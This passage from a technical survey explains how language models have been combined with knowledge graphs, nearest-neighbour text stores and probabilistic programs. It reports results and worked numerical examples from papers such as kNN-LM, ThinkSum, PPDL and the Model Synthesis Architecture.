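| Average | 15.3 | 29.3 | 38.5 |

AWD-LSTM got none right. The graph model did best on specific facts that occur rarely in text, such as birth dates, and worst on facts that appeared often in GPT-2's training text. The graph model gave "Oldham" as the state of St. Louis. The correct state was among its five most probable tokens for 59% of cities, and the researchers conclude that the graph contained the facts but the model selected the wrong relation.

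After "Barack Obama was born on", the model's three most probable tokens were "August", "4" and "1961". When the researchers changed the date in the graph to 21 March 2013, the tokens became "March", "21" and "2013" without retraining, and the source of the new answer was easy to see. This is a single example, but it shows an advantage over storing facts in weights. However, the edit affects only sentences that state the date. The model has no step that subtracts one date from another, so changing Obama's birth date would not correct a sentence about his age when he became president.

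### Summing over every route

*Latent Relation Language Models* (Hayashi, Hu and colleagues, 2019) introduces a model for which the exact sum is easy to compute. The model writes an article about a given topic and can copy only from facts about that topic. At each point, it either generates one ordinary word or copies a whole name, such as "Game Boy". The probabilities for its next step depend on the words so far, but not on how the model produced them.

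All the routes that lead to the same point can therefore share one running total. Write α(i) for the total probability of the first i words, with α(0) = 1:

α(i) = Σ_j α(j) × P(words j+1 to i in one step | words 1 to j)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "Game" as an ordinary word has probability 0.02, "Boy" after it has 0.5, and copying "Game Boy" in one step has 0.2. Then α(1) = 0.02, and α(2) = 0.02 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.21. If the next word, "console", has probability 0.1, the total becomes 0.21 × 0.1 = 0.021, with no need to track which route produced "Game Boy". A text with twenty such names has 2²⁰ routes, more than a million, but the calculation takes only one extra multiplication and addition for each name. The knowledge graph language model cannot use this shortcut, because its later probabilities depend on which entities it selected earlier.

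An exact sum also removes the need for marked training text. Hayashi and colleagues only searched the articles for names that occur in the graph, which produces false matches. "New York", for example, is another name for New York City, but it also matches the name of the state. The model learns to give such matches a low probability. Running the sum from both ends of a text gives the posterior probability of each route. In an article about Madonna's song "Sorry", the model attributed "Madonna" in "song by American singer Madonna" to the performer relation with a probability of 97%. In "written and produced by Madonna", it gave 77% to the lyricist relation and 15% to the performer relation. Unlike earlier models that copied from a graph, this model can do correct Bayesian inference about what a sentence expresses.

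Perplexity fell on all three sets of Wikipedia text. The table gives the results with Transformer-XL, a neural network from 2019, as the language model.

| Text | Names from the graph per 100 tokens | Language model alone | With stored facts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductions to articles on film actors | 6.1 | 162.7 | 76.5 | −53% |
| Introductions to articles on any subject | 3.8 | 53.0 | 45.0 | −15% |
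| Full articles on any subject | 2.1 | 33.0 | 32.2 | −2% |

The gain shrinks as the text contains fewer names from the graph, because stored facts can improve predictions only for the words that state them. The comparison also favours the hybrid because, unlike the language model on its own, it is given the topic and facts about it.

The system can copy correct facts from the graph and still make false statements, because nothing in its design checks the words it doesn't copy against the graph. Asked for an article about Sonic the Hedgehog, a platform game that Sega published in 1991, it correctly copied "Sonic Team" as the developer. But in its own words it described a 1986 role-playing game from Sony Computer Entertainment, with "SEGA" copied in brackets after the company's name. In 100 sample texts, it copied an average of 6.3 names per text, of which 5.6 fitted their sentence.

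### Using plain text as the store

A knowledge graph contains only what someone has entered as triples. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, used ordinary text as the store instead. They note that even someone who knows none of Dickens's titles can tell that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" should be followed by the same words. Language models are also good at recognizing such similarity, so their model searches stored text for similar passages and uses the words that followed them.

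They first run the language model once over the text and save, for every position, the vector of the preceding words together with the word that came next. When the system has to predict a word, it finds the saved vectors nearest to the current one. Each neighbour votes for the word that followed it, with a weight of exp(−d), where d is the squared distance. Dividing by the total turns the votes into a distribution, and the system mixes this with the language model's own prediction:

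P(word) = λ × P_neighbours(word) + (1 − λ) × P_model(word)

Suppose three neighbours of "The capital of Australia is" were followed by "Canberra" at distance 1, "Canberra" at distance 2 and "Sydney" at distance 2. Their weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.135, so "Canberra" gets 79% of the total weight. If the language model gives "Canberra" a probability of 40% and λ is 0.25, the mixture gives it about 50%. The formula has the same form as the sum over routes for "1989", except that here λ is a fixed number that the developers tune, while the knowledge graph language model computes the probability of using a fact for each word.

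On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million training tokens, Khandelwal and colleagues lowered a model's perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 by adding a store of text, without any further training. The store contained only the model's training text, so the gain came from better use of the same data. In another test, they trained a model on 100 million tokens and gave it a store of nearly 3 billion. Its perplexity was 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion. Replacing the store also adapted a model to new material. A store of books lowered a Wikipedia-trained model's perplexity on books from 34.84 to 20.47, although a model trained on books reached 11.89.

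Khandelwal and colleagues found that the cases where the method helped most typically involved rare patterns, including names and facts. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* by grouping words by frequency. The store mainly helped with common words and did not improve predictions of rare ones. Better average perplexity is therefore poor evidence that a system has become better at recalling obscure facts.

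### Lower perplexity without better text or reasoning

A nearest-neighbour store may not improve the text a model generates, even when it lowers perplexity. In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) had the small GPT-2 model continue 5,000 Wikipedia passages with and without a store. The store lowered the model's perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6, but the text generated with it shared no more named entities, such as people and places, with the real articles than the text generated without it. Three English teachers and editors compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the plain model's text 51% of the time. They found many of the choices hard and agreed unanimously on only 17 pairs, so the test could have missed a small difference.

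Wang and colleagues found that the store improved the prediction of only 42% of words and worsened the other 58%. The average can still improve because the mixing formula allows gains much larger than the losses. With λ at 0.25, a word that none of the neighbours support loses a quarter of its probability, which adds 0.29 to its negative log-probability. If the language model gives a word 0.01 and the neighbours give it 0.8, the mixture gives 0.2075, a reduction of 3.03. One such success outweighs ten of the worst possible losses. But in generated text, every slightly worse prediction can make the next sentence worse. The neighbours also became less reliable as the text grew longer, probably because the system was searching with its own output, which resembles the stored text less than human writing does.

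Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested whether the method improves reasoning. They added stores of up to 610 million tokens to Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. A general store, mostly of news and Wikipedia text, lowered Llama 2's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.63 to 9.74. Llama 2's score rose on five of nine tests that mostly reward matching patterns, such as judging whether a review is positive, but by at most 2.4 points. Its score fell on nine of eleven reasoning tests, usually by less than a point but by nearly 3 points on grade-school mathematics.

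In one of their examples, the plain model correctly answered Tesco when asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK. The combined system answered Asda, because the store contained a passage where "supermarket giant" came before "Asda". Another question asked which *Stargate SG-1* actor had appeared in an episode of *Twin Peaks*. The neighbours gave the names of actors from *Stargate SG-1*, because the search finds words that fit part of the question and cannot combine two facts.

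To see whether better search would solve this, Geng and colleagues built stores from the tests themselves, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. These are the results for Llama 3:

| Test | Perplexity, model alone | Perplexity, with the answer in the store | Score, model alone | Score, with the answer in the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 255.8 | 9.4 | 55.8 | 95.6 |
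| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 112.6 | 8.9 | 23.6 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 158.3 | 8.2 | 25.1 | 49.9 |

Perfect search helped a great deal, so poor search explains much of the failure. But on the two tests where the model had to write out an answer, scores stayed at or below 50 out of 100, even though perplexity fell by more than 90%. Averaging two distributions over the next word can make a stored word more probable, but it doesn't work out which stored word answers the question.

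### What took their place

Most systems now add stored knowledge to the prompt instead, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. They search a collection for relevant passages and paste them in front of the question. This works without access to the model's internal vectors or probabilities, and it takes one search per question instead of one per word. The model can also reason across several passages before it answers. Soru describes the usual way of using knowledge graphs with language models as similar, with a program retrieving triples and pasting them into the prompt. Some systems also check the finished text against retrieved passages.

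This arrangement no longer has explicit probabilities. No variable records which passage the answer came from or how much the model relied on it, and the weight given to a stored fact depends on how the network processes the prompt.

*MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared a nearest-neighbour store with passages in the prompt on five question-answering tests, using the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The model's average score was 32.1 alone, 32.6 with the store and 33.4 with the passages. On HotpotQA, where questions combine facts, the passages raised the score from 21.0 to 29.8, while the store left it at 21.2. However, passages lowered Llama 2's score by 3 points on HotpotQA and by nearly 9 points on Natural Questions. Small models of that generation were easily distracted by irrelevant passages, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

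Wei and colleagues kept the mixing formula but replaced the store with a separate network of 1 billion parameters, trained to imitate the distribution that the neighbours would give. Mixing its output with the language model's raised Mistral's average score to 36.1, the best in the comparison. By their figures, a store for 5 billion tokens takes 40 terabytes, while the network takes 4 gigabytes. The method also produced its first token 2.5 times as fast as the system with passages in the prompt. But the facts are again inside a network's weights, so nobody can correct one by editing an entry or trace an answer to its source.

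Other recent work keeps only one part of the older designs. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) trains a language model to look facts up in an external database instead of memorizing them, so editing the database updates the facts, as in the Obama example. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) adds to a language model a large table of learned vectors indexed by short sequences of tokens, so that the model does not have to recompute fixed knowledge each time. The design has been scaled to 27 billion parameters. Unlike the entries of a knowledge graph, these vectors cannot be read as facts. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) returns to the observation about Dickens. It blends the next-word distributions of contexts with similar meanings, and derives the mixing weights from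 mathematical bounds on the error instead of tuning them. The method needs no search when the model runs.

### Giving the facts themselves a probability

All these systems take their stored facts as given. Semantic Bayesian World Models, which Soru proposed in September 2026, would attach a probability to each fact and update it as evidence arrives. Such a model combines a vocabulary with logical rules, a prior that assigns a probability to each possible knowledge graph, a transition model that describes how actions change the world, and an observation model that gives the probability of each observation in each state of the world.

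The rules keep the prior coherent, so that, for example, a person can't be more likely to be a courier than to be a visitor. A new category can also inherit a prior from a broader one before anyone has data on it. Soru would use the same rules to repair a neural network's incoherent scores by moving them to the nearest coherent values. In the cup and container example, where the scores were 0.9 and 0.6, the nearest coherent pair by squared distance is 0.75 for both. The repaired scores are not necessarily more accurate, because if the object really is a cup, the score for "cup" has become worse.

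In Soru's main example, a home-security camera detects a person with a box at the gate at 22:04. Whether the visitor is a thief or a courier is a latent variable, and the relevant probabilities come from several sources. The police publish burglary rates, the delivery company publishes its usual hours, and the household's own records show whether a parcel is due. Soru gives no final probability, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the calculation. When a parcel is due, the prior weights are 2 for theft, 68 for a delivery and 30 for a visit. The probability of seeing a box but no clear uniform is 0.1 for theft, 0.5 for a delivery and 0.1 for a visit. The products are 0.2, 34 and 3, so the probability of theft is about 0.5%. If the household cancels the order and the weight for a delivery drops to 2, the products become 0.2, 1 and 3, and the probability of theft rises to about 5%.

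Here a change to one stored fact alters a conclusion that depends on it, which did not happen with Obama's birth date. An ordinary Bayesian network would do the same, but Soru adds a shared vocabulary that lets a program combine probabilities published separately by the police, the delivery company and the household. The transition model would also let the program compare actions. For example, switching on a floodlight would probably make a burglar leave but not a courier, so the reaction would help show which one is there.

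Soru suggests filling such a model with facts that small language models extract from web pages in many languages. The probabilities of the words they write would serve as the initial confidence in each fact, and a further method would estimate facts that no document states. The initial confidence is the weak point because, as Soru acknowledges, these probabilities vary between models and with the wording of the question. Exact updating would carry such errors into the conclusions, which is the problem Chen and colleagues suspected in their tests.

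Soru has not built or tested the system, and the paper leaves two basic problems open. First, a program has to decide whether two records describe the same person or thing, and that judgment is uncertain, so it needs its own probability. Second, exact inference over many linked facts is intractable in general, so any working version would need approximations, which could bring back some of the incoherence the design is meant to remove.

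## Calling a language model from inside a probabilistic program

Soru's design would need a very large store of facts, each with a probability, before it could answer anything. A more modest approach is to write a short probabilistic program for one kind of situation and have it query a language model whenever it needs world knowledge. The program specifies how the parts of the situation fit together, and the language model supplies probabilities that no programmer could list by hand. Lew, Tessler and colleagues built an early system of this kind to test a theory of how people think, which they describe in *Leveraging Unstructured Statistical Knowledge in a Probabilistic Language of Thought* (2020).

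### Concepts as random functions

The theory is the probabilistic language of thought. In *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg write that "Concepts are stochastic functions", meaning small probabilistic programs. On this view, people combine these functions to describe any situation they meet, much as a programmer would, and then reason about it by conditioning.

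The main example applies the tug-of-war model to ping-pong. Players' strengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and in 10% of matches a player is lazy and plays at half strength. People saw the results of invented tournaments and judged how strong one player was. Their average judgments had a correlation of 0.98 with the program's estimates. When a commentator then revealed that a player had been lazy in a particular match, the same functions, unchanged, predicted people's revised judgments with a correlation of 0.97.

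Like ping-pong, the dice program that Lew and colleagues begin with takes very little world knowledge. It picks a die with 4, 6, 12 or 20 sides, rolls it a random number of times and adds up the results. Suppose two rolls total 7 and we want to infer how many sides the die has. The chance of that total is 2/16 with four sides, 6/36 with six, 6/144 with twelve and 6/400 with twenty. Each die has the same prior probability, so dividing each chance by their sum gives posteriors of 36%, 48%, 12% and 4%.

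Shopping has the same structure, with a store instead of a die, purchases instead of rolls and a bill instead of a total. But a programmer would have to list every kind of store, what each one sells and what everything costs. GPT-2 had learned some of this from text, and one could prompt it directly to guess where somebody had spent $500. However, its answers did not seem to depend much on the amount.

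### Two functions that supply world knowledge

Lew and colleagues added two functions to Gen, a probabilistic programming language. The function `noun` fills a blank in a sentence with a word from XLNet, a language model that reads the text on both sides of the blank. The function `associated_quantity` takes a noun and a unit, such as dollars or grams, and draws a plausible number.

The numbers come from a database that Elazar, Mahabal and colleagues (2019) describe in *How Large Are Lions?* They used simple rules to find measurements in billions of English web pages, and recorded the nouns, verbs and adjectives nearby. The database has about 122 million entries, most of them rare. The method treats a number near a word as a measurement of what the word describes, so they discarded sentences with words like "not" and limited how far apart the number and word could be. Some noise remains.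 For example, the speeds recorded for "slowest car" are high, probably because the phrase often refers to the slowest car in a race.

Lew and colleagues fitted a mixture of log-normal distributions to the prices for each noun, so the logarithms of the prices follow one or more bell curves. *Are Elephants Bigger than Butterflies?* (2016) explains why this suits quantities such as size. Unlike an ordinary bell curve, a log-normal distribution gives no probability to negative sizes, and it makes an apple twice the typical size as likely as one half the typical size.

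With these functions, the shopping program is only a few lines long. In simplified notation:

```
store = noun("I went to the [?] store.")
n     = random whole number, 3 on average
repeat n times:
    item  = noun("I bought this [?] at the {store} store.")
    price = associated_quantity(item, "dollars")
total = sum of the prices
```

Each line contributes one factor to the joint distribution:

P(store, n, items, prices) = P(n) × P(store) × Π_i P(item_i | store) × p(price_i | item_i)

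P(n) = 3ⁿe⁻³ / n!, which makes two purchases 22% likely. P(store) and P(item | store) are the probabilities that XLNet gives to those words when it fills the blank in each of the two short sentences, and p(price | item) comes from the web data. The program assigns a probability to every possible shopping trip, and a user can condition on any part of it. For example, given a grocery store, it returns shopping lists, and given a total of $500, it returns stores and purchases that would explain the bill.

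The calculation is easiest to follow in a smaller program, which picks a room, an object in the room, and the object's price and weight. Suppose someone is looking for a kitchen item that costs $50, and there are only three candidates. The numbers are invented. A price density is the probability per dollar around a given price.

| Item | Prior from the language model | Price density at $50 | Product | Posterior |
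|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | 0.6 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 6% |
| Kettle | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 57% |
| Mixer | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 38% |

The products sum to 0.0053. A spoon is the most likely object in a kitchen, but it rarely costs $50. The mixer fits the price best, but the kettle is the most probable overall because it is three times as common as the mixer. The real program, conditioned on a kitchen and a price of $50, produced samples including "kettle", "saucepan" and "mixer".

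### Comparing the answers with people's

To test the programs, Lew and colleagues recruited 113 people online. Each answered 18 questions about household objects and 6 about two friends' shopping trips. The shopping questions were harder because evidence about one friend could bear on the other. In one question, both friends went to the same store and one bought cheap socks. When the other spent $20, 62% of participants thought it was a clothing store. When the other spent $2,000, only 33% did, and slightly more chose a department store.

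The researchers then checked which system gave a higher probability to each person's answer. For the household questions, they compared the program with XLNet alone, with the price and weight written into the sentence. For the shopping questions, they compared it with GPT-2, which filled the blanks in a description of both trips from left to right. The program gave the higher probability to 71% of 2,077 household answers and 73% of 418 shopping answers. Its probabilities were typically 2.4 times as high as XLNet's on the household questions and about 11 times as high as GPT-2's on the shopping questions.

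These comparisons favor the program in two ways. Only the program had the price database, so some of its gain may come from better data instead of better reasoning. Conditioning also let the program use the amount spent as evidence about the store, while GPT-2 had to name the store before reaching the amount, because the store came first in the sentence. A current model could read the whole question before answering, which would remove this second advantage. The figures also exclude answers containing words outside XLNet's vocabulary, about a fifth of the household answers and more than a third of the shopping answers.

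Some of the program's failures came from its structure. When asked for a 15-pound bathroom item, two people answered "shampoo", one at a price of $8 and the other at $90. The program gave both answers a low probability, especially the $90 one. But a bulk container of shampoo would be both heavy and expensive. The program treats price and weight as independent given the object, so it penalizes the $90 answer separately for its unusual weight and its unusual price.

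An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that 2% of shampoo comes in bulk, that a bulk pack has a 50% chance of a high price and a 50% chance of a high weight, and that an ordinary bottle has a 0.1% chance of each. A high price and a high weight then each have a probability of about 1.1%. Multiplying these gives about 0.012%, but the correct probability of both is about 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5%, roughly 40 times as high. As with the swapped laboratory samples, adding a latent variable for pack size would fix this case but not the ones that nobody foresaw. Similarly, the shopping program draws each price separately, although an expensive store tends to charge more for everything.

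Other failures came from the data. Many people answered "tablet" when asked for something light and expensive. The program rated this answer as improbable because the weights in its data were for pills. It has only one variable for the word "tablet", which has two meanings.

Lew and colleagues also had doubts about the hand-written prompts that connect the program to the language model. The program needs the probability that an object is in a kitchen, but it gets the probability of a word in a sentence about kitchens, which can change with the wording. They were unsure whether language is the right source for common sense, since infants have some before they can talk and people seldom mention what everyone knows.

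The experiment measured how closely the program's answers matched people's, and the questions had no correct answers. One participant named potatoes as a $10, 60-pound object in a bedroom, and the program scored lower for giving this answer a low probability. People's probability judgments also break the laws of probability in systematic ways, as Zhu and Griffiths's tests of probability identities showed, so a system that matched people perfectly would make the same errors. The results are better evidence that the probabilistic language of thought describes human guesses than that the hybrid is reliable about facts.

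### Importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo

The kitchen example has three possible answers, and the household program could sum over the 2,000 most probable objects in each room. The shopping program has far too many combinations of stores, items and prices to sum over. Guess-and-check also fails, because almost no simulated trip would cost exactly $500.

Importance sampling instead keeps every run and gives it a weight, which is its probability under the desired distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. The proposal is the distribution that produced the run, like the helper model in the perplexity estimates. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018) describes the simplest version, likelihood weighting, in which the proposal is the prior and the weight is the probability of the evidence given that run's choices. In 1,000 runs of the kitchen program, about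 600 would pick a spoon and get a weight of 0.0005 each, 300 would pick a kettle and get 0.01, and 100 would pick a mixer and get 0.02. The weights total 0.3, 3 and 2, and dividing each total by their sum gives the same posteriors as the table. Lew and colleagues used 200 weighted runs per shopping question and found that more runs made little difference.

The method breaks down when a program has many steps. Each piece of evidence multiplies the weights, so small differences compound until one run has nearly all the weight. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön, 2019) shows this happening with five runs after six steps, and notes that the variance of the estimate generally grows exponentially with the number of steps.

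At each step, sequential Monte Carlo advances all the runs, called particles, weights them by the new evidence, and draws a new set in proportion to the weights. If five particles have weights of 0.5, 0.4, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02, the new set of five will contain on average 2.5 copies of the first and 2 of the second, and the others will mostly be dropped. The copies then continue independently, so most of the computation goes to the runs that have fit the evidence best so far.

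In a test that Naesseth and colleagues ran with ten particles, the two methods performed similarly after 10 steps, with average log-probabilities per step of −2.76 for plain importance sampling and −2.47 for sequential Monte Carlo. After 40 steps they were −9.86 and −2.77. But with resampling, all the particles may descend from a single early one after many steps. If evidence favoring a different beginning arrives late, no particle with that beginning remains.

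*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to the words of a single text. One task was to continue "The Fed says" using no word longer than five letters. If a program only blocks the tokens that would break this rule, the model writes beginnings such as "mortg" and "infl", which have no natural continuation. The paper's program blocks the same tokens and also weights each particle by the total probability of the tokens that remained available. If permitted tokens have a total probability of 1% for a text that has just reached "mortg" and 60% for another text, the second gets 60 times the weight at that step. The particles that survive are those whose early words can be continued naturally within the rule. This improves control over wording, but the paper does not test knowledge of facts.

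### Asking about each fact separately

A language model can also supply the numbers for a calculation much simpler than a full probabilistic program. *ThinkSum* (Ozturkler, Wang and colleagues, 2022) divides each task into two stages. In the "Think" stage, the system sends the language model many small, separate queries. In the "Sum" stage, ordinary code combines the answers, usually by averaging or multiplying probabilities.

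In one example, a "binne" is any furry four-legged animal, a "bam" is a simple dwelling, and the question is who a binne bam is for. GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, gave "people" a probability of 55% and "animals" 44%. ThinkSum obtains five examples of each word, such as cat and rabbit for "binne" and hut and cabin for "bam". It then puts all 25 pairs into the sentence ("A rabbit cabin is a place for") and averages the model's probabilities for each answer. This raised "animals" to 65% and lowered "people" to 34%. Pasting the same examples into the prompt only lowered "people" to 51%, still ahead of "animals". Ozturkler and colleagues attribute this to the model's bias towards recent text, because the dwellings came last in the prompt.

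The average marginalizes over two latent variables, the kind of animal and the kind of dwelling, and gives each of the 25 combinations the same prior. A more careful version would give common animals a higher prior than minks.

Another task gives clues about the order of five objects. For instance, a brown book is leftmost, a black one is third, a purple one is to the right of the black one, and a yellow one is to the right of the purple one. The language model translates each clue into an equation or inequality, such as "black book < purple book". For every assignment of positions, the system multiplies the probabilities that the language model gives to the resulting statements, such as "3 < 4", and then sums the products. Only one of the 120 possible orders satisfies these clues, and it has the gray book second. The language model sometimes mixed up directions, translating "left of" as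 "greater than" while still numbering positions from the left. A latent variable for whether the inequalities are reversed can correct this, because the system then sums over both readings.

The tests came from BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of tasks for language models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, using either a chain of thought or ThinkSum.

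| Task | Chain of thought | ThinkSum |
|---|---|---|
| Find the word that doesn't belong | 64 | 84 |
| Judge which phrases are related | 79 | 87 |
| Put five objects in order | 39 | 77 |
| Recognize questions with no known answer | 74 | 76 |
| Combine invented words | 64 | 71 |

On the ordering task, putting the translated clues in the prompt and having the model do the rest scored only 50%, so most of the gain came from doing the search outside the model. The gain was smallest on the task that most directly tests factual knowledge. With an older version of GPT-3, ThinkSum scored 54% on that task, compared with 70% for chain-of-thought prompting.

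These results are now mainly of historical interest because models with a reasoning mode can work through cases in their chain of thought, as the newer ones did with the probabilities in Filbry and colleagues' protein test. ThinkSum also needs a person to choose the queries and the formula for every new task. Its use of separate queries is still valuable because it keeps irrelevant features of the prompt, such as the order of the examples, from affecting the answer.

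### Whole workflows as probabilistic programs

Many applications now chain several calls to a language model, with searches or other tools in between. Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, pointed out that such a chain is already a probabilistic program whose variables are strings. A chain of thought, for example, is a latent variable:

P(answer | question) = Σ_thought P(thought | question) × P(answer | thought, question)

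Summing over every possible chain of thought is infeasible, but majority voting approximates the sum by sampling several chains and counting their answers. If three of five chains lead to "Paris", its estimated probability is 60%. Dohan and colleagues proposed the framework but did not test any more elaborate inference method on it.

*PPDL* (Mandel, Baudart and colleagues, 2026) presents a practical language for calling language models from inside a probabilistic program. A developer writes the chain of calls as usual and adds scoring factors wherever the work so far can be judged. The system runs the program several times and turns the scores into weights. The developer can switch between inference methods without rewriting the program. Majority voting ignores the scores, importance sampling weights the finished runs, and sequential Monte Carlo resamples the runs at every factor.

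A factor can be a rule, such as a check for errors in code, or a language model's judgment. To get a judgment, the system asks the model whether a step is correct and divides the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false". In one example, the program had to write a function for the centered hexagonal numbers, 1 + 3n(n − 1). It first wrote a plan, which the model judged, and then the code. Four of five runs used n + 1 instead of n − 1, so a majority vote would have been wrong. The correct run received a weight of 99.99% because the model had judged the other plans incorrect.

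The distribution in this example is again over strings, whereas the variables in Lew and colleagues' shopping program stood for a store and its goods. The four wrong runs produced two pieces of code, 1 + 3n(n + 1) and 1 + 6(n(n + 1))/2, which compute the same thing, but PPDL listed them as separate results with separate probabilities. A correct answer in two wordings would also have its probability split unless the developer converted both to one form.

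For factual questions, Mandel and colleagues used Fever, a collection of claims to check. Their program lets the model search Wikipedia, has the same model judge whether each search topic is sensible and whether the evidence is sufficient, and then asks for a verdict. They tested six open models from 2025 on up to 500 claims. Every method except the single run used five runs per claim. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

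| Model | Single run | Majority voting | Importance sampling | Sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4 Small | 76.6 | 77.5 | 77.9 | 78.1 |
| Granite 4 Micro | 71.7 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.6 | 81.7 | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.5 | 87.5 | 86.7 | 87.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.9 | 81.3 | 79.9 | 81.2 |
| Average | 80.3 | 81.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |

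Running the program five times improved results by less than a percentage point on average, and weighting the runs by their scores did no better than a simple vote. Most of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated experiments. One likely reason the scores didn't help is that the factors score the search and the evidence but not the verdict, so a run with good evidence and a wrong conclusion keeps its full weight. The model that wrote the answer also does the scoring, so a false belief about the topic will probably affect both. At least one of the five runs was correct for about 90% of claims, but this doesn't mean that better scoring could reach 90%, because five random guesses on a true-or-false question include the right answer 97% of the time.

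Scoring helped much more where the factors carried independent information. On a set of basic Python tasks, Granite 4 Small solved 69.7% with a single run or a majority vote and 80.5% with importance sampling, which used an automatic check for coding errors as well as the model's own judgment. The clearest case was proving 244 mathematical statements in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a proof. With the same limit on total text, gpt-oss-120b proved about 73 statements when it revised one attempt repeatedly, 88 with forty independent attempts, and 95 with forty particles and sequential Monte Carlo, which copied the attempts that had the fewest errors. Poor factors can make results much worse. On harder programming problems, importance sampling lowered gpt-oss-20b's score from 20.8% to 8.0%.

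Another problem with the weights is that PPDL multiplies them as if each were independent evidence, even when several come from the same judge. If a model prefers one answer to another by 3 to 1 and the program asks about it twice, the odds become 9 to 1, although the second judgment may only repeat the first. The repeated medical test had the same flaw when a harmless trait caused every positive result. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that the factors need calibration and plan to work on it. They measured only accuracy, so it is not yet known whether answers to which PPDL assigns a 90% probability are correct 90% of the time.

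## Having the language model write a probabilistic program for each question

Lew and colleagues' shopping program can generate explanations for a $500 bill, but it has no variable for a sale or a stolen credit card, because people fixed its structure in advance. Current language models can write code, so a hybrid system can have one write a probabilistic program with whatever variables the question needs. A separate algorithm then runs the program and conditions it on the evidence.

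### Translating sentences into conditions and queries

*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand et al., 2023) proposed an early version of this idea, called rational meaning construction. A language model trained on code translates each sentence into a statement in a probabilistic programming language, and an inference algorithm works out which states of the world are probable given those statements. Descriptions of how the world generally works become "define" statements, observations become "condition" statements, and questions become "query" statements.

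A later system from the same research group uses this kind of translation for short invented stories about sport, or vignettes. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, describe one in which Fey and Ollie lose a canoe race to Lane and Jamie. A question then asks where Fey would rank in strength among 100 random athletes. The language model turned the result and the question into these two lines:

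```
condition(lost({team1: ['fey', 'ollie'], team2: ['lane', 'jamie'], race: 1}))
intrinsic_strength_rank({athlete: 'fey', out_of_n_athletes: 100})
```

Fey's estimated strength depends on how the world model defines `lost` and `intrinsic_strength_rank`, which the translation uses but doesn't define. In the canoe model, a team's speed is the average of its members' speeds, and each member's speed depends on a lasting strength and on the effort made in that race. Conditioning on the loss therefore lowers the estimates of Fey's and Ollie's strength and makes it more likely that one of them wasn't trying hard.

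*From Word Models to World Models* demonstrates the approach in four domains: predicting tug-of-war matches, working out relations in a family tree, reasoning about kitchen objects on a table, and inferring people's goals and plans. In the last two, the programs use existing software such as physics simulators and planning algorithms. Older systems for translating sentences into formal statements relied on hand-written rules or on training examples from one subject, so they handled unfamiliar language poorly, whereas language models handle a much wider range of language. But the paper describes itself as prospective and uses small illustrative examples, so it is better evidence that the approach is possible than that it is reliable.

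### Building the world model as well

A world model written in advance has the same limitation as the shopping program. If a commentator mentions that an athlete has had an energy drink, a tug-of-war model with variables for only strength and effort can't use the remark. Toward the end of the 2023 paper, the language model also writes new definitions and entire world models. Wong and colleagues turned this into a fixed procedure, the Model Synthesis Architecture, and tested it against people's judgments.

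Ideally, a system would condition on the question and on everything it knows. That is intractable, and most of the knowledge is irrelevant anyway. The architecture replaces it with a small program written for the occasion:

P(answer | question, all knowledge) ≈ P(answer | small program)

The approximation holds if the system selects the relevant knowledge and the program represents it correctly. Inference within the program is coherent even when these conditions fail, so coherent answers are not evidence that they are met.

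The procedure has five stages. The test used Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from 2024. In one tug-of-war vignette, the commentary is that Ness's energy drink has just kicked in.

1. The language model translates the results, the questions and the commentary into code. The remark about Ness becomes a condition on a function, `took_energy_drink`, that nobody has defined yet.
2. It writes down the relevant background knowledge in ordinary sentences. Here this includes the statement that an energy drink affects the match in which the athlete took it.
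3. It lists the variables and which ones depend on which. In a similar vignette, where Kay has pulled a shoulder muscle, an athlete's effective pulling strength depends on intrinsic strength, effort and any earlier injury. Wong and colleagues found that the finished programs followed the background text more accurately when the model made this list first.
4. It writes a program in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language, and defines every function that the first stage left undefined.
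5. An inference algorithm runs the program and returns a probability distribution for each question.

In simplified notation, the drink enters the program like this:

```
condition(took_energy_drink(Ness))
pull = 1.3 × pull if took_energy_drink(athlete), otherwise pull
```

The 1.3 is the language model's own estimate that an energy drink makes an athlete pull 30% harder. The evaluation compares the system's final answers with people's, so it doesn't test whether such numbers are realistic.

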